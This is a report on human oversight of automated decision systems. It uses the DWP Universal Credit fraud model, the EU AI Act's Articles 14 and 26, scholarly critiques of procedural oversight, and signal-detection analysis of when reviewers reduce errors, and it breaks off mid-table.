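# Human oversight of AI systems: whether it works, and who should decide when it applies

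## What human oversight is and what the dispute is about

Human oversight of an AI system means arrangements that let a person monitor the system in use and disregard, change or stop what it does. An AI system here is software that infers from the data it receives how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers use such systems in matters that seriously affect people's lives, and many laws allow this only if someone can check and overrule the outputs. Lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much this requirement achieves and who should decide when it applies.

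### From a score to a decision

A claimant of Universal Credit, a British benefit for people with little or no income, can ask for an advance if bills fall due before the first payment arrives. In 2024/25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million such advances, worth about £0.8 billion. Staff used to verify every claimant's circumstances at an in-person appointment before paying an advance. A machine-learning model now does part of this checking. DWP trained it on the outcomes of past advances, and it estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent from the characteristics of the claim. If the score passes a threshold, the request goes to a member of staff, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel.

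*Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, describes the rest of the process. An employee examines the available information and approves or declines the request. The employee never sees the score and does not learn that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests, so a request under review may not have scored high. A claimant who is refused can appeal or make another request.

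The employee is the reviewer, the person who checks the system's outputs or actions. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's output. The employee overrides the model whenever they pay an advance it classed as high risk, although in this unusual design they don't know that it did so. The trigger is the condition that brings a person in. Here, it is the threshold on the score and, for the control group, the random draw.

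DWP calls the human decision "the ultimate safeguard" and states that a human makes all payment decisions. That cannot be quite right, because the same record compares the delay for referred requests with the delay for requests "that are approved automatically". DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, similarly reports that an advance approved by an employee after referral takes a median of one day longer than one that no fraud control picked out. DWP probably means that the model alone refuses nobody. The position of the trigger therefore determines which of the system's mistakes a reviewer could find. An employee reviews an honest claimant's request if it scores high, but sees a fraudulent request with a low score only if the random draw or another fraud control selects it.

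### Forms of oversight

The DWP employee decides each case that arrives. Looser arrangements are common, and the usual names for them come from the 2019 ethics guidelines of a European Commission expert group. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter In Principle, explains the three forms. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish without a person's active decision. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A human in command controls the system as a whole, including whether to use it, but does not follow individual decisions. If a company let a system set pay rises, for instance, the person in command would check that the overall results kept to some level of parity, without looking at individual employees' rises.

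These labels are somewhat ambiguous. The guidelines, as quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, define the first form as a "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. But a person can be able to intervene without the process having to wait for their decision. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) remove the ambiguity by defining each role according to what happens without the person's input. A person in the loop is a "gate", meaning that no output takes effect until they contribute. A person on the loop is a "switch", able to redirect a process that otherwise runs on its own. Someone whose sign-off is mandatory is therefore a gate, even if the sign-off is routine, while someone who has a few minutes to veto an automatic decision is a switch.

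When a reviewer is overworked, cases pile up if each one needs approval, but they go through unchecked if the system proceeds unless someone intervenes. Requiring approval still guarantees only that somebody acts, because a signature after two seconds' thought counts as much as one after an hour's.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a driver who must confirm each lane change and may overrule the car's choice of route, but could never react in time to correct its emergency braking. The driver might still adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, as distinct from live monitoring and from the periodic review of logs, which can only improve later decisions. When software acts quickly and at scale, they think limits set in advance may remain workable where live monitoring does not. In its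 guide for companies, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, says that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the other checks on it must be.

### Provider, deployer and high-risk system

More than one organisation is usually responsible for these arrangements. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes between providers and deployers, which are defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a bank, hospital or public agency, uses the system under its own authority. DWP lists no third party as involved in developing its model, so under the EU definitions it would be both a provider and a deployer, though the Act does not govern a British department's use of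 the model in Britain.

When two organisations share the work of oversight, it matters a good deal which does what. The provider designs the screen, decides what information appears on it and builds the means of overruling or stopping the system. The deployer picks the reviewers, trains them and sets how many cases they must clear in a day. Either can defeat the other's efforts. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade its use, a problem that better software would not have fixed.

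The Act's main oversight duties, in Article 14, apply to high-risk systems, which are those in the categories subject to its strictest duties short of a ban. These include systems that evaluate whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits. A system can be high-risk even if an official makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance gives the examples of a tool that only recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit, and one that flags applications for possible fraud before a person takes over, much as at DWP. The Commission treats the flagging tool as high-risk because a flag exposes the applicant to scrutiny, delay or possible refusal. This reasoning seems sound, since an applicant loses time under suspicion even if a reviewer later reverses a wrong refusal. A tool that only translates the application falls under an exception.

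### What brings a person in

Triggers differ in what sets them off, and a single system may combine several.

- The type of decision can be enough, for example if an official must decide every refusal of a benefit whatever the system's output.
- A score or confidence threshold sends a case to a person when the system's estimate passes a set value, or when its confidence in that estimate falls below one.
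- A random sample puts some cases before a reviewer regardless of their content.
- A request by the affected person, such as an appeal, brings a reviewer to a case that might otherwise have stayed closed.
- The type of action matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, which may have to issue an approval prompt and wait for a person's permission before making a payment or deleting a file.
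- The reviewer's own initiative is the trigger when someone who is monitoring the system notices a problem and steps in unasked.

The fifth of these is older than the software. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the idea of a person who authorises consequential actions comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and the idea of a person who prevents unintended harm comes from aviation. Legal rules and professional habit also overlap in practice. For example, in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a definition in which people intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should.

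Every kind of trigger leaves some cases unseen. The EDPS would like a welfare system to hand over to a person any claim that does not fit its criteria, for example when income records conflict with the declared income. But it warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built a mechanism for handing over. Sampling, as the EDPS describes it, usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, although in DWP's control group the employee reviews requests before payment. Errors in cases outside the sample remain uncorrected. People can appeal only if they know there is something to appeal against, and they do not always know that an automated system was involved in their case.

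### What oversight is meant to achieve

People who favour human oversight want fewer errors and protection for rights, for instance against a system that treats one group of applicants worse than another. They also want the affected person to get a hearing and somebody to answer for the decision afterwards. AESIA gives this accountability as a reason never to hand control entirely to a system, even where that would be more efficient.

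A reviewer does not have to serve all four aims. An official who meets a claimant, listens and explains the outcome has given a hearing, even if the official misses a calculation error behind the refusal. A specialist who corrects such errors without speaking to claimants makes decisions more accurate but does not give anyone a hearing. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises the work of Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, who sorts the reviewer's possible roles by whether they concern the output, the process or accountability. She thinks people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's outputs, but can provide the "ear" to which affected people have a right. If she is right, a law that requires human review in order to catch errors may not achieve that aim, though it may provide something else of value, such as a hearing.

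Accountability is the aim that an organisation can most easily satisfy on paper, because it only has to put someone's name on the file. Fink points out that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they had neither the time nor the understanding to influence, which she describes as setting the human up for failure. The EDPS adds that after an accident, people tend to blame the individual operator and leave in place the design and management faults that made the accident likely.

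### The two questions

The first question is whether the reviewer catches the system's mistakes or only completes a required step. In this report, oversight is effective if it measurably reduces errors or harm compared with the same system without it. Oversight is procedural if it meets the formal requirements, whether or not it reduces errors or harm. The same arrangement can be both, and a well-run one should be. Critics complain that much oversight is only procedural.

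The number of overrides is not enough to judge whether oversight works, because reviewers also override correct outputs. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer overrides 40 of the wrong outputs, a detection rate of 40 per cent, and 45 of the 900 correct ones, a false override rate of 5 per cent. If every override turns a wrong output into a correct one or the reverse, 60 of the original errors remain and the reviewer adds 45, so the total rises from 100 to 105. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, review reduces the number of errors only when *d* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). For a given detection rate, the more accurate the system is, the lower the false override rate must be for review to reduce errors. This calculation counts all errors equally, but a wrongful refusal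 that leaves a family without food may matter more than several wrongful payments, which is why the definition mentions harm as well as errors.

DWP's published figures show how easily this question can go unanswered. The department reports that its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than random selection. It calculates that figure by comparing employees' decisions in the two groups, and its fairness analysis counts a referral as correct if the employee declined to pay. Both measures judge the model by employees' decisions, so the results would not reveal whether those decisions were often wrong.

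Views on whether oversight works range from qualified support to fundamental doubt. Gaube and colleagues regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but warn that poor design gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. The EDPS fears that organisations will test their systems too little because they expect the reviewer to catch any errors. In Principle reports a more radical objection from critics of AI regulation, that nobody can properly oversee a machine whose abilities exceed their own. It answers that EU lawmakers chose to keep people in charge despite such doubts, and that only people understand the wider setting in which a system operates. The first point is about values and may justify having a reviewer, but it gives no reason to expect that the reviewer will find the errors.

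The second question is who should decide when human review is required. A legislature can specify in a statute which types of decision need it, and a regulator can issue more detailed rules and revise them more easily. The provider knows where its system tends to fail. The deployer knows its caseload, but it also pays the reviewers, so it has a reason to set the threshold so that few cases reach them. As far as the public record shows, DWP built its model, employs the people who check it and assesses the results itself, and it withholds the figures on how often it uses the model.

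## What the law asks of reviewers, and the charge that it is only procedure

If a welfare office in the EU bought a fraud-flagging tool like DWP's, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act would govern human oversight of the tool. Article 14 covers how the provider builds it, and Article 26 covers how the office uses it. Critics say organisations can satisfy rules like these without catching any more errors. How far that is true of the Act depends a good deal on its wording.

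### What the provider must build

The main duty, which comes first in Article 14, is that the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). A tool that showed a caseworker a red flag but no way to look into the claim behind it would probably fail this duty.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Under paragraph 3, the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can choose to build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

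Paragraph 4 turns to the reviewer. The provider must supply the system in such a way that reviewers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
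- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Except for paragraph 5, which adds a stricter rule for some biometric systems, the article doesn't require a person to take part in each decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for oversight failures, summarizes the duty as requiring that a human be able to override, not that a human be present.

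### What the deployer must add, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Beyond this, the deployer is free to organise its own staff and resources. The article sets no caseload limit or minimum time per case, although an inspector could argue that a reviewer with ninety seconds per file lacks the "necessary support".

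Nobody has to comply with either article yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding on essential public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products covered by Annex I. Providers and deployers get the same extra time, because the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones the first three sections of the high-risk chapter together.

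For the meantime, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points to product liability. A revised EU directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, introduces duties to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume a defect, subject to rebuttal, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

### Results and steps

Some of these duties require a provider to take a step, such as installing a stop button. Others require a result, so the provider meets them only if its measures work.

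| Provision | Who must comply | What it calls for | Result or step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | Provider | A system that people can oversee effectively | Result |
| Article 14(2) | Provider | Oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks | Result, but only as an aim |
| Article 14(4)(a) and (c) | Provider | Reviewers who can understand the system and interpret its output correctly | Partly a result, since someone could test their understanding |
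| Article 14(4)(b) | Provider | Reviewers who can remain aware of automation bias | Step |
| Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Provider | The means to override and stop the system | Step |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Competent, trained reviewers with authority and support | Step |

The split leaves a gap between the two organisations. The provider's article says the design must make it possible to oversee the system "effectively", but the deployer's article does not contain that word. Suppose a provider builds a system that an expert with an hour per case could oversee very well. The deployer then assigns trained staff with full formal authority but gives them four minutes per case. The staff miss errors, and each organisation can argue that it met its obligations.

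A required step can even hinder the result it is meant to produce. DWP hides the model's score from its employees, which may well protect them from automation bias, since they cannot defer to a number they never see. But an employee who does not know that a model made the referral can hardly remain aware of the risk of over-relying on it, or interpret its output. A provider with the same design in the EU would have to argue that these abilities were not "appropriate" in its case, or give the oversight role to somebody who sees the scores.

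### Green's survey of 41 policies

The Act is one of many rules that rely on a reviewer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines what governments expect of that person, using 41 documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, 8 were official guidance and 10 concerned American risk-assessment tools for criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted the documents into three groups by the central principle behind the human role.

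- Twenty documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions. The model for many of them is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Twelve let the affected person ask for a human to intervene afterwards.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. A Canadian directive, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision in federal cases with a high impact.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. They include a Washington State law on facial recognition and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

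These numbers apply only to the documents Green collected, not to the world's laws as a whole. He found the documents through searches, academic articles, news stories and the websites of particular tools. The ten American documents make up most of the second group.

Green first finds that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. He thinks restrictions on solely automated decisions achieve little because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public systems. An agency can also avoid the restrictions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well. Police officers in London who reviewed live facial recognition matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead.

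Green's criticism of the third group bears most directly on the AI Act. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but he finds three common elements: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works and does not depend on it. These are nearly the same as the abilities in Article 14(4). He argues that most officials can already disagree with the system and tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

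The survey shows only what policymakers assume. Green relies on other researchers' studies for the claim that people cannot do the job, including experiments with laypeople, whose results may not carry over to experienced officials. He cites contrary evidence from one evaluation, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better design could bring some improvement. His evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that people cannot do the job reliably than for the claim that they cannot do it at all.

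### Legitimacy and blame

Second, Green argues that when governments require oversight that does not work, the requirement makes faulty systems look acceptable. His example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but it allowed judges to consult the scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion and saw a written list of the concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

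Green thinks this reasoning defeats itself. If a score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some. The argument is slightly overstated, since a score could change the outcome of a few close cases without determining sentences in general. But Green's main point still holds, which is that the court responded to its doubts about the tool by relying on the judge, without evidence that judges can tell which scores are wrong.

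Green argues that the requirement also shifts blame down to the people who use the system. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds that the chief and the vendors, who chose to introduce the system, were more responsible than the people who used it.

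Elish (2019) calls the position of such operators a moral crumple zone, which arises when people misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system's behaviour. *Moral Crumple Zones* studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the moral version protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

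The Detroit case fits this description only in part, because the detective could have investigated further before the arrest, as Green concedes. The Polish job centres fit it better, because blaming advisers there for wrong categories would have meant blaming them for outputs that some managers had forbidden them to change.

The hazard Elish describes can also look like a purpose of oversight. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, list accountability among the reasons for requiring oversight. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable, they note, so naming an overseer makes it easier to allocate liability. But the provider and the deployer are usually companies or public bodies, which can be liable whether or not there is a reviewer. The system's lack of legal personality therefore does not explain why an employee should carry the responsibility.

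### The empty shell

Green looks mainly at how well people perform, while the Finnish legal scholar Riikka Koulu asks why lawmakers find the requirement so attractive. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) examines the EU policy papers that preceded the Act. Courts and agencies already work through human decision-makers, so a human overseer fits existing law without much change. The requirement is also easy to write into a technical specification and to verify, because digital records show that a person pressed the button or ticked the box.

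Koulu worries that this convenience turns oversight into a value in itself, which would make it an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. She found little in the policy papers about how the overseer and the system must interact for oversight to protect those rights.

She adds that the role may weaken human judgment further. An official who decides cases exercises discretion, for example by recognising that an unusual family situation does not fit the standard rule. When the official becomes an overseer, much of that discretion moves to the people who set the system's parameters in advance. Koulu also notes that statutes, internal guidelines and office habits already limited officials' discretion before computers arrived. Her article is a theoretical argument and a warning, and does not measure how often oversight is an empty shell.

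Companies can exploit the same appearance of control in their publicity. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues and leaves out uncomfortable facts. They trace the loop to control engineering. In a remotely operated robot, information travels from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the machine, forming a loop in which a person can be placed. A benefit decision has no such return path. The phrase therefore does not specify what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether intervening has any effect.

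Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human in a decision process has and what evidence there is for it. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim of human involvement likely to be humanwashing. DWP's description of its employees as "the ultimate safeguard" would be hard to defend under this test, because the department's figures do not show whether the employees' decisions are right. The test seems harsh, though, because missing evidence may only mean that nobody has checked. *Humanwashing* analyses the language of such claims in general and leaves the study of particular products to later fieldwork.

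*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the label "fictional human oversight" more narrowly, for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need. Article 26(2) covers expertise and authority fairly clearly. The other three would have to come under "support", including protection for, say, a caseworker whose overrides annoy a manager.

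### One bias, and the wrong addressee

The most detailed criticism of the Act's wording concerns half a sentence in Article 14(4)(b), which names automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find the choice of bias somewhat arbitrary. Reviewers may also suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. The Act mentions neither, and its legislative history does not explain why.

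They also object that the provision requires only awareness. Psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, and its causes include tiredness, workload, task complexity and screen design. A reviewer who knows about the bias can still succumb to it at the end of a long shift. A smaller caseload might reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, but the literal wording doesn't cover such a measure. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notice requirement, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy.

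The duty falls on the provider because the Act grew out of product safety law, which regulates whoever makes the product. But the bias arises at the deployer, which controls many of its causes, such as workload. This mismatch may be smaller than it appears. Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer's duty to provide competence, training and support can plausibly be read in light of Article 14, in which case the deployer would have to address the causes it controls. This requirement is not in the text, and a deployer could contest it.

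Reviewers can also trust a system too little. A provider that fears liability for automation bias might design its system to make reviewers doubt it, with warnings about unreliability on every output. Reviewers would then override more correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people those outputs concerned. Article 14 does not mention this bias against the system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest the omission might reflect a preference for human error over a transfer of power to machines. That preference would be defensible, but it is not the same as reducing errors.

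Melanie Fink's 2026 commentary on Article 14 gives more prominence to the working environment. According to Leiden University's summary, she organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and the environment they work in. The first two clearly correspond to parts of Article 14(4). The environment depends mostly on the deployer and includes many of the causes of automation bias, but the Act covers it in the least detail. Fink warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. She recommends defining the goals of oversight in advance and matching them to tasks that people can perform well.

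### How well the defences hold up

Defenders of the Act can point out that the word "effectively" in Article 14 is legally binding. Baum and Laux argue that a person who merely rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even if no decision can take effect without their signature. They therefore think Article 14 demands more than a human presence. Laux and Ruschemeier, despite their criticisms, agree that effectiveness is the legal standard. They say that a provider that never checks whether its awareness measures work would make the requirement meaningless. A breach can lead to a substantial fine, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the Act's penalties as a strong incentive to comply.

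This shows that the Act requires more than a person sitting at the screen, but not how much a reviewer has to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can be effective: people may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the combination outperforms either alone. Article 14 does not specify which of these it requires, and it sets no minimum detection rate.

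Proving a breach would also be difficult. One wrong decision rarely shows that automation bias was at work, because a reviewer can also approve a wrong output after careful thought. People sometimes disagree about which outputs are wrong, which makes a detection rate hard to calculate. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider of recruitment software treats selection as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the selection fails the test. A reviewer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's formula.

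Another defence is that authorities can inspect and enforce procedure, whereas a vague demand for good results might go unenforced. An inspector can try the stop button, read the training records and ask who has authority to override. For automation bias, Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert review of the oversight conditions the most practical form of proof. The experts could, for example, check decision timestamps for signs of inattention. Koulu fears that such logs will serve as proof of merely formal compliance, but they could also reveal that a reviewer approves a file every two seconds.

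Inspection can show that oversight fails more easily than it can show that oversight works. If reviewers lack the authority to override the system, their detection rate is zero in practice, and an inspector can establish this without further research. The inspector does have to look beyond the official rules, as the Polish job centres show. But finding that reviewers have authority, training and ten minutes per case shows only that oversight could work, because they may still miss the errors.

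Defenders can also say that critics expect too much of one measure. Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the other requirements have been applied, and the Act separately requires technical documentation, record-keeping and transparency. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system, since it cannot address every risk. Fink accepts the principle but warns that a human in the loop should not become an excuse for weakening the other safeguards.

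This correctly describes the Act's structure, but that structure makes the reviewer's task harder, because the better the other safeguards work, the fewer errors remain to find. If those safeguards left only 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, a reviewer who caught all 10 but also overrode 5 per cent of the correct outputs could add about 50 new errors.

Under the Act, human review can also help remove the other safeguards. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude from its own assessment that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one of the grounds is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, then no longer apply, although the reviewer may still over-rely on the system. This is close to Green's fear that a human presence would make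 a system acceptable without anyone checking whether the human helps. His evidence that this happens in general is weaker, because he gives telling examples but does not compare agencies with and without an oversight requirement.

The last defence is that a hearing is valuable even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Fink's idea of the reviewer as an "ear" is one version of this. Koulu cites social psychology research which found that people's sense of having a fair hearing depends on being able to speak their mind, and not necessarily on written reasons. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing pupil and learns that the pupil has a learning disability or looks after siblings at home. The teacher can then extend a deadline or arrange support, whereas applying a fixed standard would only have recorded the failure. The conversation in this example also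 leads to a better decision, so the value of a hearing is not always separate from accuracy.

Koulu herself acknowledges that courts and agencies already handle many routine cases without any personal encounter, and she thinks that encounters and discretion become decisive mainly in exceptional circumstances. A hearing is also worth less if the official who listens has no power to change the outcome.

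More seriously, Articles 14 and 26 do not provide for a hearing. The overseer they describe monitors a system and could do the whole job without meeting an applicant. The deployer must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but neither article requires anyone to listen to their reply. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly puts its aims of fairness, accountability and empathy into practice, and they blame, among other things, its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight. If a hearing is the main reason for having a reviewer, the law would have to give applicants a right to speak to the reviewer and give the reviewer enough time to listen.

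## Whether a reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one

A reviewer with full authority, good training and enough time can still miss a system's mistakes because they look just like its correct outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying this problem with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks where a person must judge from unclear evidence whether something is there, such as a weapon in a suitcase. A reviewer must judge whether there is an error. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in the same terms and point out that a reviewer may fail because the relevant cue is not accessible in time or because the reviewer does not notice it.

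### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a caseworker checks a system's decisions on benefit claims. On average, wrong decisions look more suspicious to the caseworker than correct ones, but a correct decision can rest on a messy file and a wrong one on a tidy file. Sensitivity is how well the caseworker can tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The threshold is how suspicious a decision must look before the caseworker objects. A caseworker who lowers the threshold catches more errors but also overrides more correct decisions. Catching more errors without overriding more correct decisions requires greater sensitivity.

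Researchers calculate sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", from the detection rate *H* and the false override rate *F*:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell-shaped normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. A reviewer who overrides 69 per cent of wrong outputs and 31 per cent of correct ones therefore has a d′ of about 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Shown one wrong and one correct output side by side, that reviewer would find the wrong one more suspicious about 76 per cent of the time. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 overrides both kinds equally often and is no better than chance at telling them apart.

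*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the threshold as *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]. The threshold is 0 for a neutral reviewer and positive for one who is reluctant to object.

An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers suggests why it helps to distinguish a reviewer's ability to see an error from their willingness to object to it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) showed each teacher a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. In one version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. The teachers' own marks were 22 per cent further from the fair mark when they were told the 5 came from an AI system than when they were told it came from a colleague. The list made the error equally easy to see whatever the label, so the label probably changed the teachers' willingness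 to object. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

### When review reduces errors

As in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, review helps only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they create. For yes-or-no answers, where an override turns one answer into the other, and with *p* as the system's error rate, this means

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*

or, after rearranging, *H*/*F* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. The left side says how many times likelier the reviewer is to override a wrong output than a correct one. The right side is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one, which depends on the system alone.

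Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and the reviewer's d′ is 1, which is a realistic value. In *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee had 12 experienced teachers judge an AI system's scores for teaching videos. Some of the scores were deliberately wrong, and the teachers' ability to tell them from the right ones corresponds to a d′ of about 1.

| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors left |
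|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0.31 | 138 | about 3,000 | about 3,100 |
| Reluctant | 0.15 | 0.02 | 29 | 196 | 367 |

The neutral reviewer catches most of the errors but makes the results about fifteen times worse. The reluctant reviewer objects to only 2 per cent of correct outputs, but that is still too many because there are 49 correct outputs for each wrong one.

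An even more reluctant reviewer would do slightly better. If all errors count equally, the reviewer leaves the fewest by objecting only to evidence at least 49 times more likely to come from a wrong output than from a correct one. With a d′ of 1, such evidence is so rare that this reviewer would override about one output in 80,000, which in practice would be indistinguishable from having no reviewer.

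The result changes when a missed error and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* includes this difference in its formula for the best threshold, which falls as a missed error becomes more harmful relative to a false alarm. In the example, neutral review reduces total harm once a missed error does more than about 22 times as much harm as a newly created one. That may well be true if the errors are missed tumours and an unnecessary override leads only to a second scan. The result also depends on what an override does. If it only sends the case to a colleague, a false override takes some time but need not create an error. But if there are many possible answers, a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another, which makes the condition harder to meet.

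*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Its condition for success, nearly the same as the one above, is that the AI must be wrong more often than right when the clinician's judgment prevails over the AI's. Only three of the seven studies met this condition.

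In one study where human review failed to improve on the AI, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions with the help of a simulated AI. The published counts show that they corrected 203 of its 306 wrong outputs (66 per cent) but also rejected 249 of its 1,242 correct ones (20 per cent), so accuracy fell from 80 per cent for the AI alone to 77 per cent. In a study where review succeeded, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. They corrected 42 per cent of its wrong outputs and rejected 5.5 per cent of its correct ones, and accuracy rose from 73 per cent for the AI alone to 80 per cent. The two groups were almost equally able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, with a d′ (a measure of this ability) of about 1.3 for the radiologists and 1.4 for the endoscopists. If the radiologists had overridden their AI at the endoscopists' rates, they would also have been more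 accurate than the AI alone.

In all four failures, the clinicians mostly deferred too little to the AI. The radiologists, for example, kept a wrong diagnosis despite a correct AI answer 238 times, and gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI answer only 21 times. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it, but their counts fit this explanation poorly.

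### Why accurate systems are harder to oversee

A better system needs a more capable reviewer. The table shows what a reviewer who catches half of all errors needs to break even.

| System's error rate | Correct outputs per wrong one | Highest tolerable *F* | d′ needed |
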